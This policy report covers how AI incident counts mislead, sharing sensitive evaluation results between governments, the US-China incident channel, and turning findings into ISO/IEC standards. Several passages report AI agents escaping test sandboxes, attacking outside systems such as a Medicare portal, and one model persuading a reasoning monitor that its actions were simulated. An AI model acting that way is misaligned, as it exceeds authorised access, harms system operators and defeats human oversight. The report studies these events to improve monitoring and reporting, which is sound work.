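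News coverage also affects incident counts. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor tracks incidents that appear in the media, according to the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*. A celebrity deepfake is therefore more likely to appear there than a faulty decision about somebody's benefits, and a country with many technology reporters will probably seem to have more incidents. The monitor also includes events in which nothing has gone wrong yet, so its entries can't all be counted as harms. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is an entry about a product launch, with an AI-generated explanation that the model could cause serious harm.

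Some events appear more than once. On 10 August 2026 the monitor had two overlapping entries. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot escaping test environments. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) covers models from the first three companies reaching outside systems from Irregular's tests. OpenAI has also published an account of the events at AISI and Irregular, and Irregular has published another, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. An analyst who counted every entry and account separately could record one faulty test environment as half a dozen incidents.

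Many actions or agents can also be counted as one incident. The AI Incident Database (2026) files all 19 of the actions in AISI's tests as a single incident. METR (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which most people would also call one incident. Event counts are useful for studying how often containment fails, while agent counts are better for measuring the scale of each failure, so it makes no sense to add the two together.

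If analysts can match duplicates across two lists, they can use them to estimate the total number of incidents, including those on neither list. Suppose a regulator's list has 60 incidents and a press database has 40, with 20 on both. The press database then includes a third of the regulator's incidents. If it also includes a third of all incidents, the total is about 120, although the two lists contain only 80 different ones. This method assumes that the lists are independent. Well-known incidents are likely to be on both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

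### The country that looks more dangerous

Suppose country A requires companies to report AI incidents and checks that they do, while country B makes reporting voluntary.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Share reported | 70% | 10% |
| Reports | 70 | 30 |
| Tasks done by AI agents | 50 million | 100 million |
| Real incidents per million tasks | 2 | 3 |
| Reports per million tasks | 1.4 | 0.3 |

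B has three times as many incidents as A, but A files more than twice as many reports. Dividing reports by use doesn't correct for this difference in reporting, even when the usage data are accurate. Judged by reports per task, A looks almost five times as dangerous as B, although its real incident rate is a third lower.

Trends mislead in the same way. If B passes a strict law, the real number of incidents there might fall to 200 while the share reported rises to 60%. Reports would then rise from 30 to 120, and opponents of the law could say that incidents had quadrupled since it passed.

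A negotiator can avoid this mistake with rough estimates of the reporting shares. If experts estimate that companies in A report between 50% and 90% of incidents, A's 70 reports imply between 78 and 140 actual incidents. If companies in B report between 5% and 20%, its 30 reports imply between 150 and 600. These ranges don't overlap, so B probably has more incidents. When ranges overlap, the negotiator can't use them to rank the two countries.

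### What the numbers can support

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure exists. Anthropic admits that before these incidents its tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has since added one. AISI turned its own incident into a repeatable simulation, and UK AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Incident reports are probably most useful in standards work as scenarios for tests, because a failure rate can't be calculated without the total number of runs, which tests record and incident reports lack.

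Counts can also help to rank hazards for attention if the gap between them is large. With 200 reports of one hazard and 20 of another, the order is wrong only if people are less than a tenth as likely to report an incident of the second kind. Such a large difference in reporting is unlikely between two kinds of online fraud, but it is plausible between fraud, which has victims who complain, and an agent misbehaving inside a laboratory. A rare hazard that could do great damage may still deserve to come first.

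Incident records are particularly useful for checking whether a control would have worked. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of its incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents it examined in depth. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Three incidents are too few to estimate a success rate, but knowing why the monitor missed a case shows what to fix.

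Anthropic also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with and without a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. Even a complete count of incidents could not have shown this difference. Given these results, a standard that only required developers to state an agent's limits at the start of a task would rely on a control that may weaken as the agent works.

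### How reporting rules affect the data

Compulsory reporting takes away a company's choice about which incidents to reveal. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. A reporting requirement also makes the absence of reports informative, since a company that files nothing either had no reportable incident or broke the rule. But McGregor points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, so most near misses stay out of the data. A company that fears penalties may also write as little as possible, or avoid looking for incidents. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR's outside investigation, and a company interested only in compliance might not have found it. Audits and lower reporting thresholds would help, but would also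 produce many trivial reports.

Voluntary reports can be much franker than mandatory ones. AISI and Anthropic both published their total numbers of test runs and described their own mistakes, which few reporting forms would have required. Wei and Heim observe that a reporting system designed for learning rarely works well for punishment too, because the prospect of a fine deters the people who know most from reporting. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, where they have long experience and face fewer disputes over liability. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, starts with definitions and voluntary reporting.

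Voluntary data can stop arriving just when it would be most useful. After AISI's incident, Anthropic kept a new Claude model out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. McGregor concedes that after eight years the hoped-for network of companies and governments sharing incidents has not appeared. If voluntary reports fall by half, nobody can tell whether AI has become safer or companies are just reporting less.

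CSET proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. The argument for this is that different people see different incidents, so a combined system should capture more of them. In AISI's tests, a bystander publicly warned that the agent's code was malicious. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten other systems contribute.

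More reporting channels also bring more duplicates, and each channel misses an unknown share of cases, so a combined total would be harder to interpret than any single channel's count. This is a good reason to publish each channel's data separately, with a shared identifier for each event. Mandatory reports could then show trends, as long as the reporting rules stay the same, voluntary reports could explain causes, and citizens' reports could reveal incidents the other two missed.

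On data quality alone, the mixed system seems the best of the three, but it still wouldn't produce an incident rate. Calculating one would require companies to also report how much their systems are used, for example the number of agent tasks per quarter, broken down by task type and by which safeguards were on. They may resist for commercial reasons, but usage figures don't document harm, so reporting them should create much less of the legal risk that makes companies reluctant to report incidents.

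## Sharing sensitive results with other governments

Governments also withhold some of their test results. An institute may know which prompts make a model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Another country testing the same model could use those prompts, but sending them abroad is riskier than sending a pass rate.

### What stops results from crossing borders

Some results contain dangerous technical detail. If testers persuade a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, anyone who reads the transcript can learn both the chemistry and how to get around the model's safeguards. Test questions can be sensitive even when their content is harmless, because every copy that leaves the institute adds to the risk that models will be trained on them.

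Trade secrets are another obstacle. Institutes often test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, so they may not be free to pass on the results. Even a single score can reveal how good a company's next product is. OpenAI temporarily limited how the British institute, AISI, could process its models' reasoning, which suggests that a developer would want even tighter conditions for a government it has no agreement with.

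If a test used classified methods, the government that ran it can normally share the details only with countries cleared to receive them, and those countries need its consent to pass them on. This rules out sharing the details through a committee like SC 42, which circulates its drafts to dozens of national bodies. Legal privilege can also discourage a company from giving results to its own government in the first place. Most US federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that a company which voluntarily gives a privileged document to an agency loses the protection against everyone else too.

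Finally, a government may not want to reveal a national weakness. The Vancouver exercise's finding about phone scams in Telugu is useful to other countries whose languages get little safety testing, but also to anyone who wants to defraud Telugu speakers. If a government learned that a new model could break into its power grid, it might reasonably fix the grid before telling even an ally.

### Canada's case for selective disclosure

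*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), is the Canadian institute's contribution to the Network's series on open questions. The institute would have evaluators share as much as possible by default, because other people need the details to interpret a result, judge its quality, repeat the test and find its flaws. It says evaluators should always disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. The institute would withhold three kinds of detail and offer a substitute for each.

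| What to withhold | Why | What to share instead |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets with dangerous content, such as questions and answers about making weapons | They could help an attacker | How the evaluator built and checked the dataset, a description of its contents, and perhaps synthetic examples |
| Jailbreaks and other successful attacks on a model | Publishing them would give attackers a playbook | A general description for the public, and the method itself for developers and trusted institutes |
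| A large part of a benchmark's questions | Developers' models could train on them | The remaining questions, with the hidden ones as a check |

The amount of detail also depends on the audience. The public gets the least, while trusted bodies, such as governments and members of the Network, can receive more under suitable controls. Developers may need a full account of a weakness to fix it. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could see even the dangerous datasets.

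This is a sensible way to handle dangerous detail and spoiled tests. It does not deal with trade secrets, classification, privilege or national embarrassment, where lawyers and ministers are likely to have more say than evaluators. Also, if the evidence for a safety limit stays within the Network, most delegations to SC 42 have to vote on the limit without seeing why it is needed.

### Ways to share less than everything

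| Method | What the receiving government can verify | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Whether the findings fit together and match its own tests | Whether the testing was sound, and what the summary leaves out |
| Tiered access | The prompts, transcripts and grading, if its officials are in the trusted tier | Whether the file is complete |
| Held-back test items | The published questions, and scores on them | Whether the hidden questions are any good |
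| A partner runs the test at home and returns only scores | The questions and grading rules, if it wrote the test | Which model the partner used, how hard it tried, and whether the scores are true |
| Outside review of the unredacted file | The reviewer's published reasoning and independence | The withheld evidence itself |

A summary is much more useful if it lists what is missing. An evaluator could send the minimum record described earlier and mark the sensitive fields "withheld". A foreign expert would then know that the evaluator had held back the attack prompts, for example, and could ask for them through a more secure route.

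Tiered access lets governments check each other's results most closely, but the officials who see the evidence may be unable to explain it to their own delegation at a standards meeting. Governments therefore need to agree in advance on a version of each finding that delegates can quote in public.

Holding back test items also helps evaluators detect contamination. Suppose an institute splits a benchmark at random, publishing 300 questions and keeping 100 hidden. A new model then gets 82% of the published questions right and 68% of the hidden ones. The 14-point difference has an expanded uncertainty of about 10 points, so the model has probably trained on the published questions or something close to them. With only 30 hidden questions, the uncertainty would be about 18 points, and the same difference would be weak evidence of contamination. Another reason to hide a large share, according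 to ISED, is that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators still disagree about how large the share should be.

The testbed that NIST launched in July 2026 keeps all of its test data hidden, or "sequestered", according to ExecutiveGov. A foreign government that receives only the scores can't inspect the questions and has to trust that they are sound. It could check the testbed indirectly if one of its country's developers submitted a model that the government's own institute had already tested. A surprising score would be a reason to investigate, although it wouldn't show which test was wrong.

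A government can send its test to a partner country, which runs it on a model there. This suits a partner that can't give foreigners access to the model or its transcripts, but the government that wrote the test has to trust the partner with the questions. It also needs some protection against false scores. Suppose the partner runs 200 tasks and sends a hash of each transcript, a short code that will no longer match if anyone edits the text. The government that wrote the test then picks 20 tasks at random and asks for those transcripts. If the partner misreported 20 of the 200 results, the sample would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. This check would not detect a partner that secretly used a weaker model for every task.

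### How withheld evidence changed METR's view

An outside reviewer can read a sensitive report in full and publish a judgement for people who can't. METR has done this several times with Anthropic. For a review in March, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's May *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on non-public material, found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

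The clearest example of withheld evidence making a difference is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic's 186-page report, published in August, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. METR reviewed the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

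The withheld examples changed METR's view of the monitoring, but its overall risk rating still matched Anthropic's. The monitoring may matter more to a standards committee, because a committee that knew only the public version might have used Anthropic's monitoring as a model for everyone else. A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited abilities may also not hold for the next model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, has a heading saying, in effect, that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. That is accurate, but a government that received only that line would learn nothing about the monitoring.

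Readers also need to know how much the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. A later METR report covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR warned that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had been redacted. An outsider can follow the reasoning much further in the first report than in the second. A standard could easily require every review to state how important the redacted material was to its conclusions.

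A reviewer can still miss evidence the company never hands over. Companies that choose their own reviewers may also prefer lenient ones. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, two policy researchers writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, propose that an industry association or government agency choose and pay the auditors. For reviews meant to persuade foreign governments, it would help if several countries had a say in choosing the reviewers.

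### The US-China incident channel

All these methods assume some trust between the two sides. The United States and China trust each other much less, but in September 2026 they agreed to tell each other about AI incidents.

- 20–23 September: Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*.
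- 25–26 September: both governments announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "SI" and China's State Council wrote "AI".
- 11 November: the US Treasury released remarks in which Bessent described prompt notices about serious incidents involving either country's models. He gave no start date and did not explain how the two sides would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).
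- 19 November: Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the September announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would pass on. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the channel.

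The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have answered these questions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that mentioned this.

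Both sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place or settled anything.

### Whether either government has anything to send

Lee and Hedlin object that the two governments have agreed to pass on information that their own companies don't give them. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some state laws do. A White House agreement with the industry commits companies to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to tell a regulator. Lee and Hedlin put CAISSI's budget at $15 million, more than the $10 million in the Associated Press story but only about a sixth of AISI's.

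China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share oversight and some lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs. Chinese developers also release many models openly, and then know much less about how people use and alter them.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, describes the same gap in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks both countries first need rules that make large companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

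The objection is strong if the channel is meant to give early warning. OpenAI didn't document the June break-in at the Medicare portal until August. If the portal had been Chinese, the US government would have had nothing to send for weeks, and after that only what OpenAI chose to tell it. The American practices from October call for developers to inform CAISSI and the NSA, which should help, but they are voluntary.

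The case for a reporting law is weaker if the channel between governments is meant to stop an accident from looking like an attack. The country whose systems an AI agent enters may notice before the developer does. It can then ask the other government whether the agent came from a company there, and that government can question its companies even without a reporting law. The answer would be slow, but still much better than no answer.

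The harder problem is getting the other government to believe the answer. If Washington replied that an agent had acted without instructions, Beijing could not confirm this from its own server logs alone. The company could supply the times and commands from the agent's transcript for Beijing to check against those logs. A match would show that the company had found the right agent, but not whether anyone had told it to attack. The rest of the transcript would be better evidence of that, but it might reveal how the model works and how to break into the site. Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree before the first emergency on which parts of a transcript they would exchange.

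Even a channel that worked well would probably give standards writers little data, since its notices would be few, confidential and limited to serious cases. The dialogue could help them more. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Test methods are usually less sensitive than results, and China could discuss them with the United States without joining the Network.

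## Turning findings into a draft standard and negotiating it

A test method or incident finding becomes part of a standard only when someone drafts it as a clause and enough national delegations accept the wording. Delegations argue over individual clauses, and different kinds of clauses need different evidence.

### Which evidence supports which clause

Drafters can check a definition by giving the same twenty incident descriptions to readers in several countries and counting how often the readers classify them the same way. Borderline cases help most, because even a thousand chatbot errors that everyone classifies alike would not show where the definition is unclear. One borderline case is the OpenAI agent that tried and failed to get past the access controls of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If German and Japanese readers classify this case differently, the draft probably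 needs to state whose controls have to fail.

Test methods depend on different laboratories getting similar results. In the Network's pilot exercise, most of one gap in maths scores came from the limit on how much the model could write and the way the software extracted answers. That is good evidence for a clause requiring testers to report both settings, though it doesn't show what the limit should be. Drafters can also use comparisons between laboratories to judge how much precision to require. If competent institutes follow the draft method and still differ by five points, a rule that a model fails if it misses a target by two points is unworkable.

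To write a clause about a control, drafters need results with and without that control. Anthropic's replays with and without a reminder provide this comparison, and they support a clause that has operators repeat an agent's limits during long tasks. But the replays come from one company and one model. Until another institute gets a similar result on other models, a recommendation ("should") is safer than a requirement ("shall").

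Data can't settle what threshold a standard should set. Suppose a draft allows at most one unauthorised action per 10,000 agent tasks. In a country whose agents do 100 million tasks a year, that permits up to 10,000 unauthorised actions a year. Incident reports can help estimate how much damage they would do, but whether that damage is acceptable depends on what people would gain from the agents, who would bear the harm and how cautious the country wants to be.

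Data can still show whether a threshold is testable. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester needs about 30,000 independent runs with no unauthorised actions to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. If one such action occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total. AISI made 122 attempts at the challenge in which agents attacked real targets. If a committee adopted the one-in-10,000 threshold for tests of that difficulty, nobody could check it at a reasonable cost.

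People also disagree about who should make the judgement. Biometric Update reports that Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, demands a formal role in shaping any UN framework, and that the campaign group Democracy Without Borders demands global citizens' assemblies on AI. Standards committees consist largely of technical experts, many from industry. They are well placed to judge whether a limit is measurable, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

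### One clause, word by word

The following clause is an invented example. Words in bold rest on evidence and words in italics are choices.

> If a developer's AI agent *accesses* an outside system *without authorisation*, the developer *shall* notify **that system's operator** *within 72 hours* of **first documenting the access**, **whether or not the developer has established the cause**. The notice shall give **the times of the access with their time zone**. The developer shall keep the agent's transcript for *at least twelve months*.

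| Words | Basis |
|---|---|
| "shall" | Choice. "Should" would make it a recommendation |
| "the operator of each outside system" | Services Australia had to close the hole in its Medicare portal and did not know about it |
| "accessed without authorisation" | Choice. It leaves out failed attempts, which some countries would want to count |
| "within 72 hours" | Choice, within limits that evidence can set |
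| "first documenting the access" | A period counted from the Medicare breach itself would have ended before OpenAI knew of it |
| "whether or not the developer has established the cause" | The developer may need a long investigation to rule out a planted instruction |
| "the times of the access with their time zone" | Accounts of the Medicare delay differ by a day, apparently because they mix time zones |
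| "at least twelve months" | Choice. The Medicare case suggests a minimum of about three months |

Evidence narrows some of the choices the delegations have to make. If victims typically keep server logs for 90 days, a notice that arrives on day 100 is too late for them to check the developer's account. That rules out a very long deadline, but not 24 hours or a week. A shorter deadline gets warnings to victims sooner but produces more mistaken reports, so the delegations have to decide whether late warnings or mistaken reports are worse.

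Most of the evidence here comes from a single incident, and a sceptical delegate could fairly point that out. Two or three similar cases from other developers and countries would make the clause much easier to defend.

If the delegations can't agree on 72 hours, they can write "within the period set by applicable law" and keep everything else. The draft incident standard, ISO/IEC 25870, leaves the deadline and other matters to national law. Deferring to national law makes agreement more likely, but it also means that two countries could both follow the standard while one hears of a breach in a day and the other in three months.

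### From proposal to published standard

An institute starts with its country's mirror committee. The institute can advise the national standards body and may get one of its experts nominated to an SC 42 working group, as Kristina Fort suggests in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. A document then goes through the following stages under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' procedural rules.

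| Stage | What happens | What it needs to pass | Voting or comment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | A member proposes a topic, usually with an outline | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five that promise experts | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | Consensus in the group, with no national vote | None fixed |
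| Committee draft | National bodies send comments, sometimes over several rounds | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if that is in doubt | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry draft (DIS) | All ISO and IEC members may vote and comment | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final draft (FDIS), often skipped | Members vote yes or no on a finished text | The same majorities | About 8 weeks |
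| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | No further vote | None |

The whole process usually takes about three years. Balloting takes up only part of that time, and much of the rest is spent drafting and answering comments.

Abstentions don't count in the enquiry vote. Suppose 40 of SC 42's 48 participating members vote yes or no, and nobody outside the committee votes. A two-thirds majority would be 27 votes, but no more than ten members may vote against, so the draft needs 30 votes in favour, and 11 against would block it. The Network has nine national members plus the EU, which has no vote in ISO. Even if all nine had seats and voted together, they would need two more votes to block a draft and 21 more to pass one.

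Data has the most influence early, in the working group, where members take part as individual experts and can still change the structure of the text. Later, an institute has to use formal comments. Each comment names a clause, gives a reason and proposes new wording, and the committee has to record its response. A specific comment is much more likely to change the draft than a long evaluation report attached to a vague complaint. A useful comment based on the Network's pilot might read: "Clause 6.2. The draft does not ask testers to report the output limit. In a three-country comparison, this setting and answer extraction accounted for about six points. Add: 'The tester shall report the maximum output length and the method of extracting answers.'"

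A negative vote in the enquiry must also come with technical reasons to count, so a delegation that distrusts a limit needs evidence or a technical argument against it.

The incident standard is due in October 2027, and the timetable is getting tight. One committee-draft round and the enquiry together take at least 20 weeks, not counting translation and work on the comments. An institute that wants its incident cases to affect the list of fields should probably have them ready in early 2027.

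### Quicker documents

ISO and IEC also publish two kinds of document that skip the enquiry vote. A technical specification can contain requirements, but it covers a subject that is still developing or has too little support for a full standard. It needs a two-thirds vote of the committee's participating members, and the committee reviews it after three years. A technical report contains only information, such as survey results or a description of current practice, and needs a simple majority. Under the fast-track procedure, a committee member can also propose that an existing standard from elsewhere go straight to the enquiry stage.

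Technical reports and technical specifications suit AI testing quite well. A technical report could describe the Network's three joint exercises and explain why the scores differed. A technical specification could then require testers to report certain settings, and the committee could revise it before a full standard would be due for its first review. The fast track would suit the Network's guidance less well, because the guidance is mostly advice and someone would first have to rewrite it as requirements.

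But documents produced more quickly have had less scrutiny. The wider membership of ISO and IEC never votes on a technical specification, so a government outside the committee can ignore it more easily.

### Where the testing and incident standards stand

In August 2024 SC 42 had 31 published standards and 35 under development, according to Fort. Its early work focused on terminology and management, and testing came later. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, which applies established software-testing practice to AI systems, came out in 2025 as a technical specification. The red-teaming part of the series is closer to the work of national institutes, whose records of successful and failed attacks would be useful to it.

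In Europe, JTC 21's projects besides EN 18286 cover risk management, data quality, bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and several of these could make much more use of test results. Because the work was running late, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let the most delayed drafts go to publication after a successful enquiry, without a separate final vote. This saves months but gives national bodies one fewer chance to object.

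ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has moved faster than either. The British government published a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025 and took it to ETSI. ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April and into a full European standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026. The process took about a year, partly because the drafters began with finished wording. But the code came from policy work and public consultation, so it is a better precedent for turning national rules into a standard than for turning test results into one.

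ETSI and ISO each have a process for incident reporting standards, and McGregor credits the OECD's reporting framework with starting both. The common origin should help, since both can use the same basic fields. But the two committees could easily differ on small matters, such as whether one break-in at four websites counts as one event or four. If they do, national databases will need a conversion table, and some detail will be lost in conversion. A country with experts on both committees could prevent much of this by sending the same set of test cases to each.

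### Fort's three models

Countries can also negotiate standards outside SC 42. Fort compares three groupings of countries by responsiveness (how quickly they can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether affected countries and groups take part and accept the result) and expertise.

| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states, based on the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, testing methods, management processes |
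| The United States with China, perhaps joined by those states | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, working through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology, and interfaces between systems |

The reasoning is that some kinds of standards depend more on values than others. Like-minded countries can agree on a threshold because they accept similar levels of risk, while shared terms are useful only if nearly everyone adopts them. The United States and China could start with incident response because it benefits both and builds trust. Fort expects the groupings to work in parallel, with the smaller ones passing finished drafts to SC 42.

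That last step seems both the most useful part of the scheme and the hardest. If ten countries have already agreed on a text, the others may see the SC 42 process as a request to approve it. They would probably be more receptive to a draft that comes with its test data and two or three open questions than to a finished one.

The first model is weaker than it was in 2024 because it assumes that the United States is among the like-minded states, and the American government has stayed out of both main declarations of 2026. Fort rates the third model low on expertise because most national standards bodies are generalists, and warns that they could come to depend on industry for advice. An institute can fix this in its own country by joining the mirror committee.

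### What the 2026 initiatives promise

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the first of the year's declarations on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Union. They ask developers for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which the call doesn't define. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

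The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French president Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, contains more specific commitments on data. Signatories commit to publishing the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to creating a public repository (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also recognise the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. The text gives the Network a role in making methods and results more comparable.

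Official lists of the declaration's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch page from the following day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, its list was still changing. By 23 November, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

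The wording differs too. The Dutch page and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian page does not. A delegate who quotes the call to support a clause on checking test results should therefore say which version they are quoting.

Neither the United States nor China signed in Paris, nor did Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did join the discussion. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The promise to publish is at least easy to check, because anyone will be able to see in a year's time whether a repository exists.

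Five of the Network's ten members were on the September list: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Britain, Canada, France and Japan were on the Dutch version of the Paris list. South Korea and the United States were on neither, though South Korea may have joined since. The other eight members have therefore endorsed some form of shared incident reporting, which should make it easier for them to propose joint text in SC 42.

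On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants it within a year, with more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He also asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). His call was an appeal to all member states, so it has no signatories and is not binding. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor must decide how hard to push for the framework.

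A year is also much less time than ISO normally takes to develop a standard. One proposed the day after the speech would normally be published in late 2029, so the framework can't count on a new standard. It could refer to existing documents, or to a technical specification that SC 42 had already started.

The next large meeting is the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) names the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they have to hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a UN review in September 2027. After the first Dialogue, in Geneva, its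 co-chairs reported that governments still differed on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance.

National data can reach the Dialogue through the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, though the Dialogue has not committed to collecting it. The panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, and Guterres has urged AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports. An institute could send the panel results that would otherwise reach only the Network. That would matter most to countries without institutes of their own. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

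| Initiative | Nearest of Fort's models | What it offers on data | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call of 21 September | Like-minded states, with wider membership | Shared reports of serious incidents, access for evaluators | US, China, Britain, France |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Like-minded states, plus companies | Results in one format, a public repository, aligned incident classes | US, China, Google, Meta |
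| Secretary-General's call, 23 November | All countries | Comparable assessments, common terms, openness about near misses | Nobody has signed it |
| Global Dialogue, May 2027 | All countries | Findings from the scientific panel | Open to all UN members |
| US–China dialogue | The United States with China | Notices of serious incidents, perhaps an exchange of testing practices | Every other country |

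The UN General Assembly, where all countries have a vote, is badly divided on AI. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that one of the Assembly's committees passed a Russian resolution on AI in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, and Western governments voted against it. Excluding abstentions, 58% voted in favour, and an ISO enquiry draft with that result would fail both of ISO's approval criteria. The comparison is slightly unfair because the vote was about who controls AI, not how to test it, but that is a good reason to keep measurement questions out of resolutions like this one.

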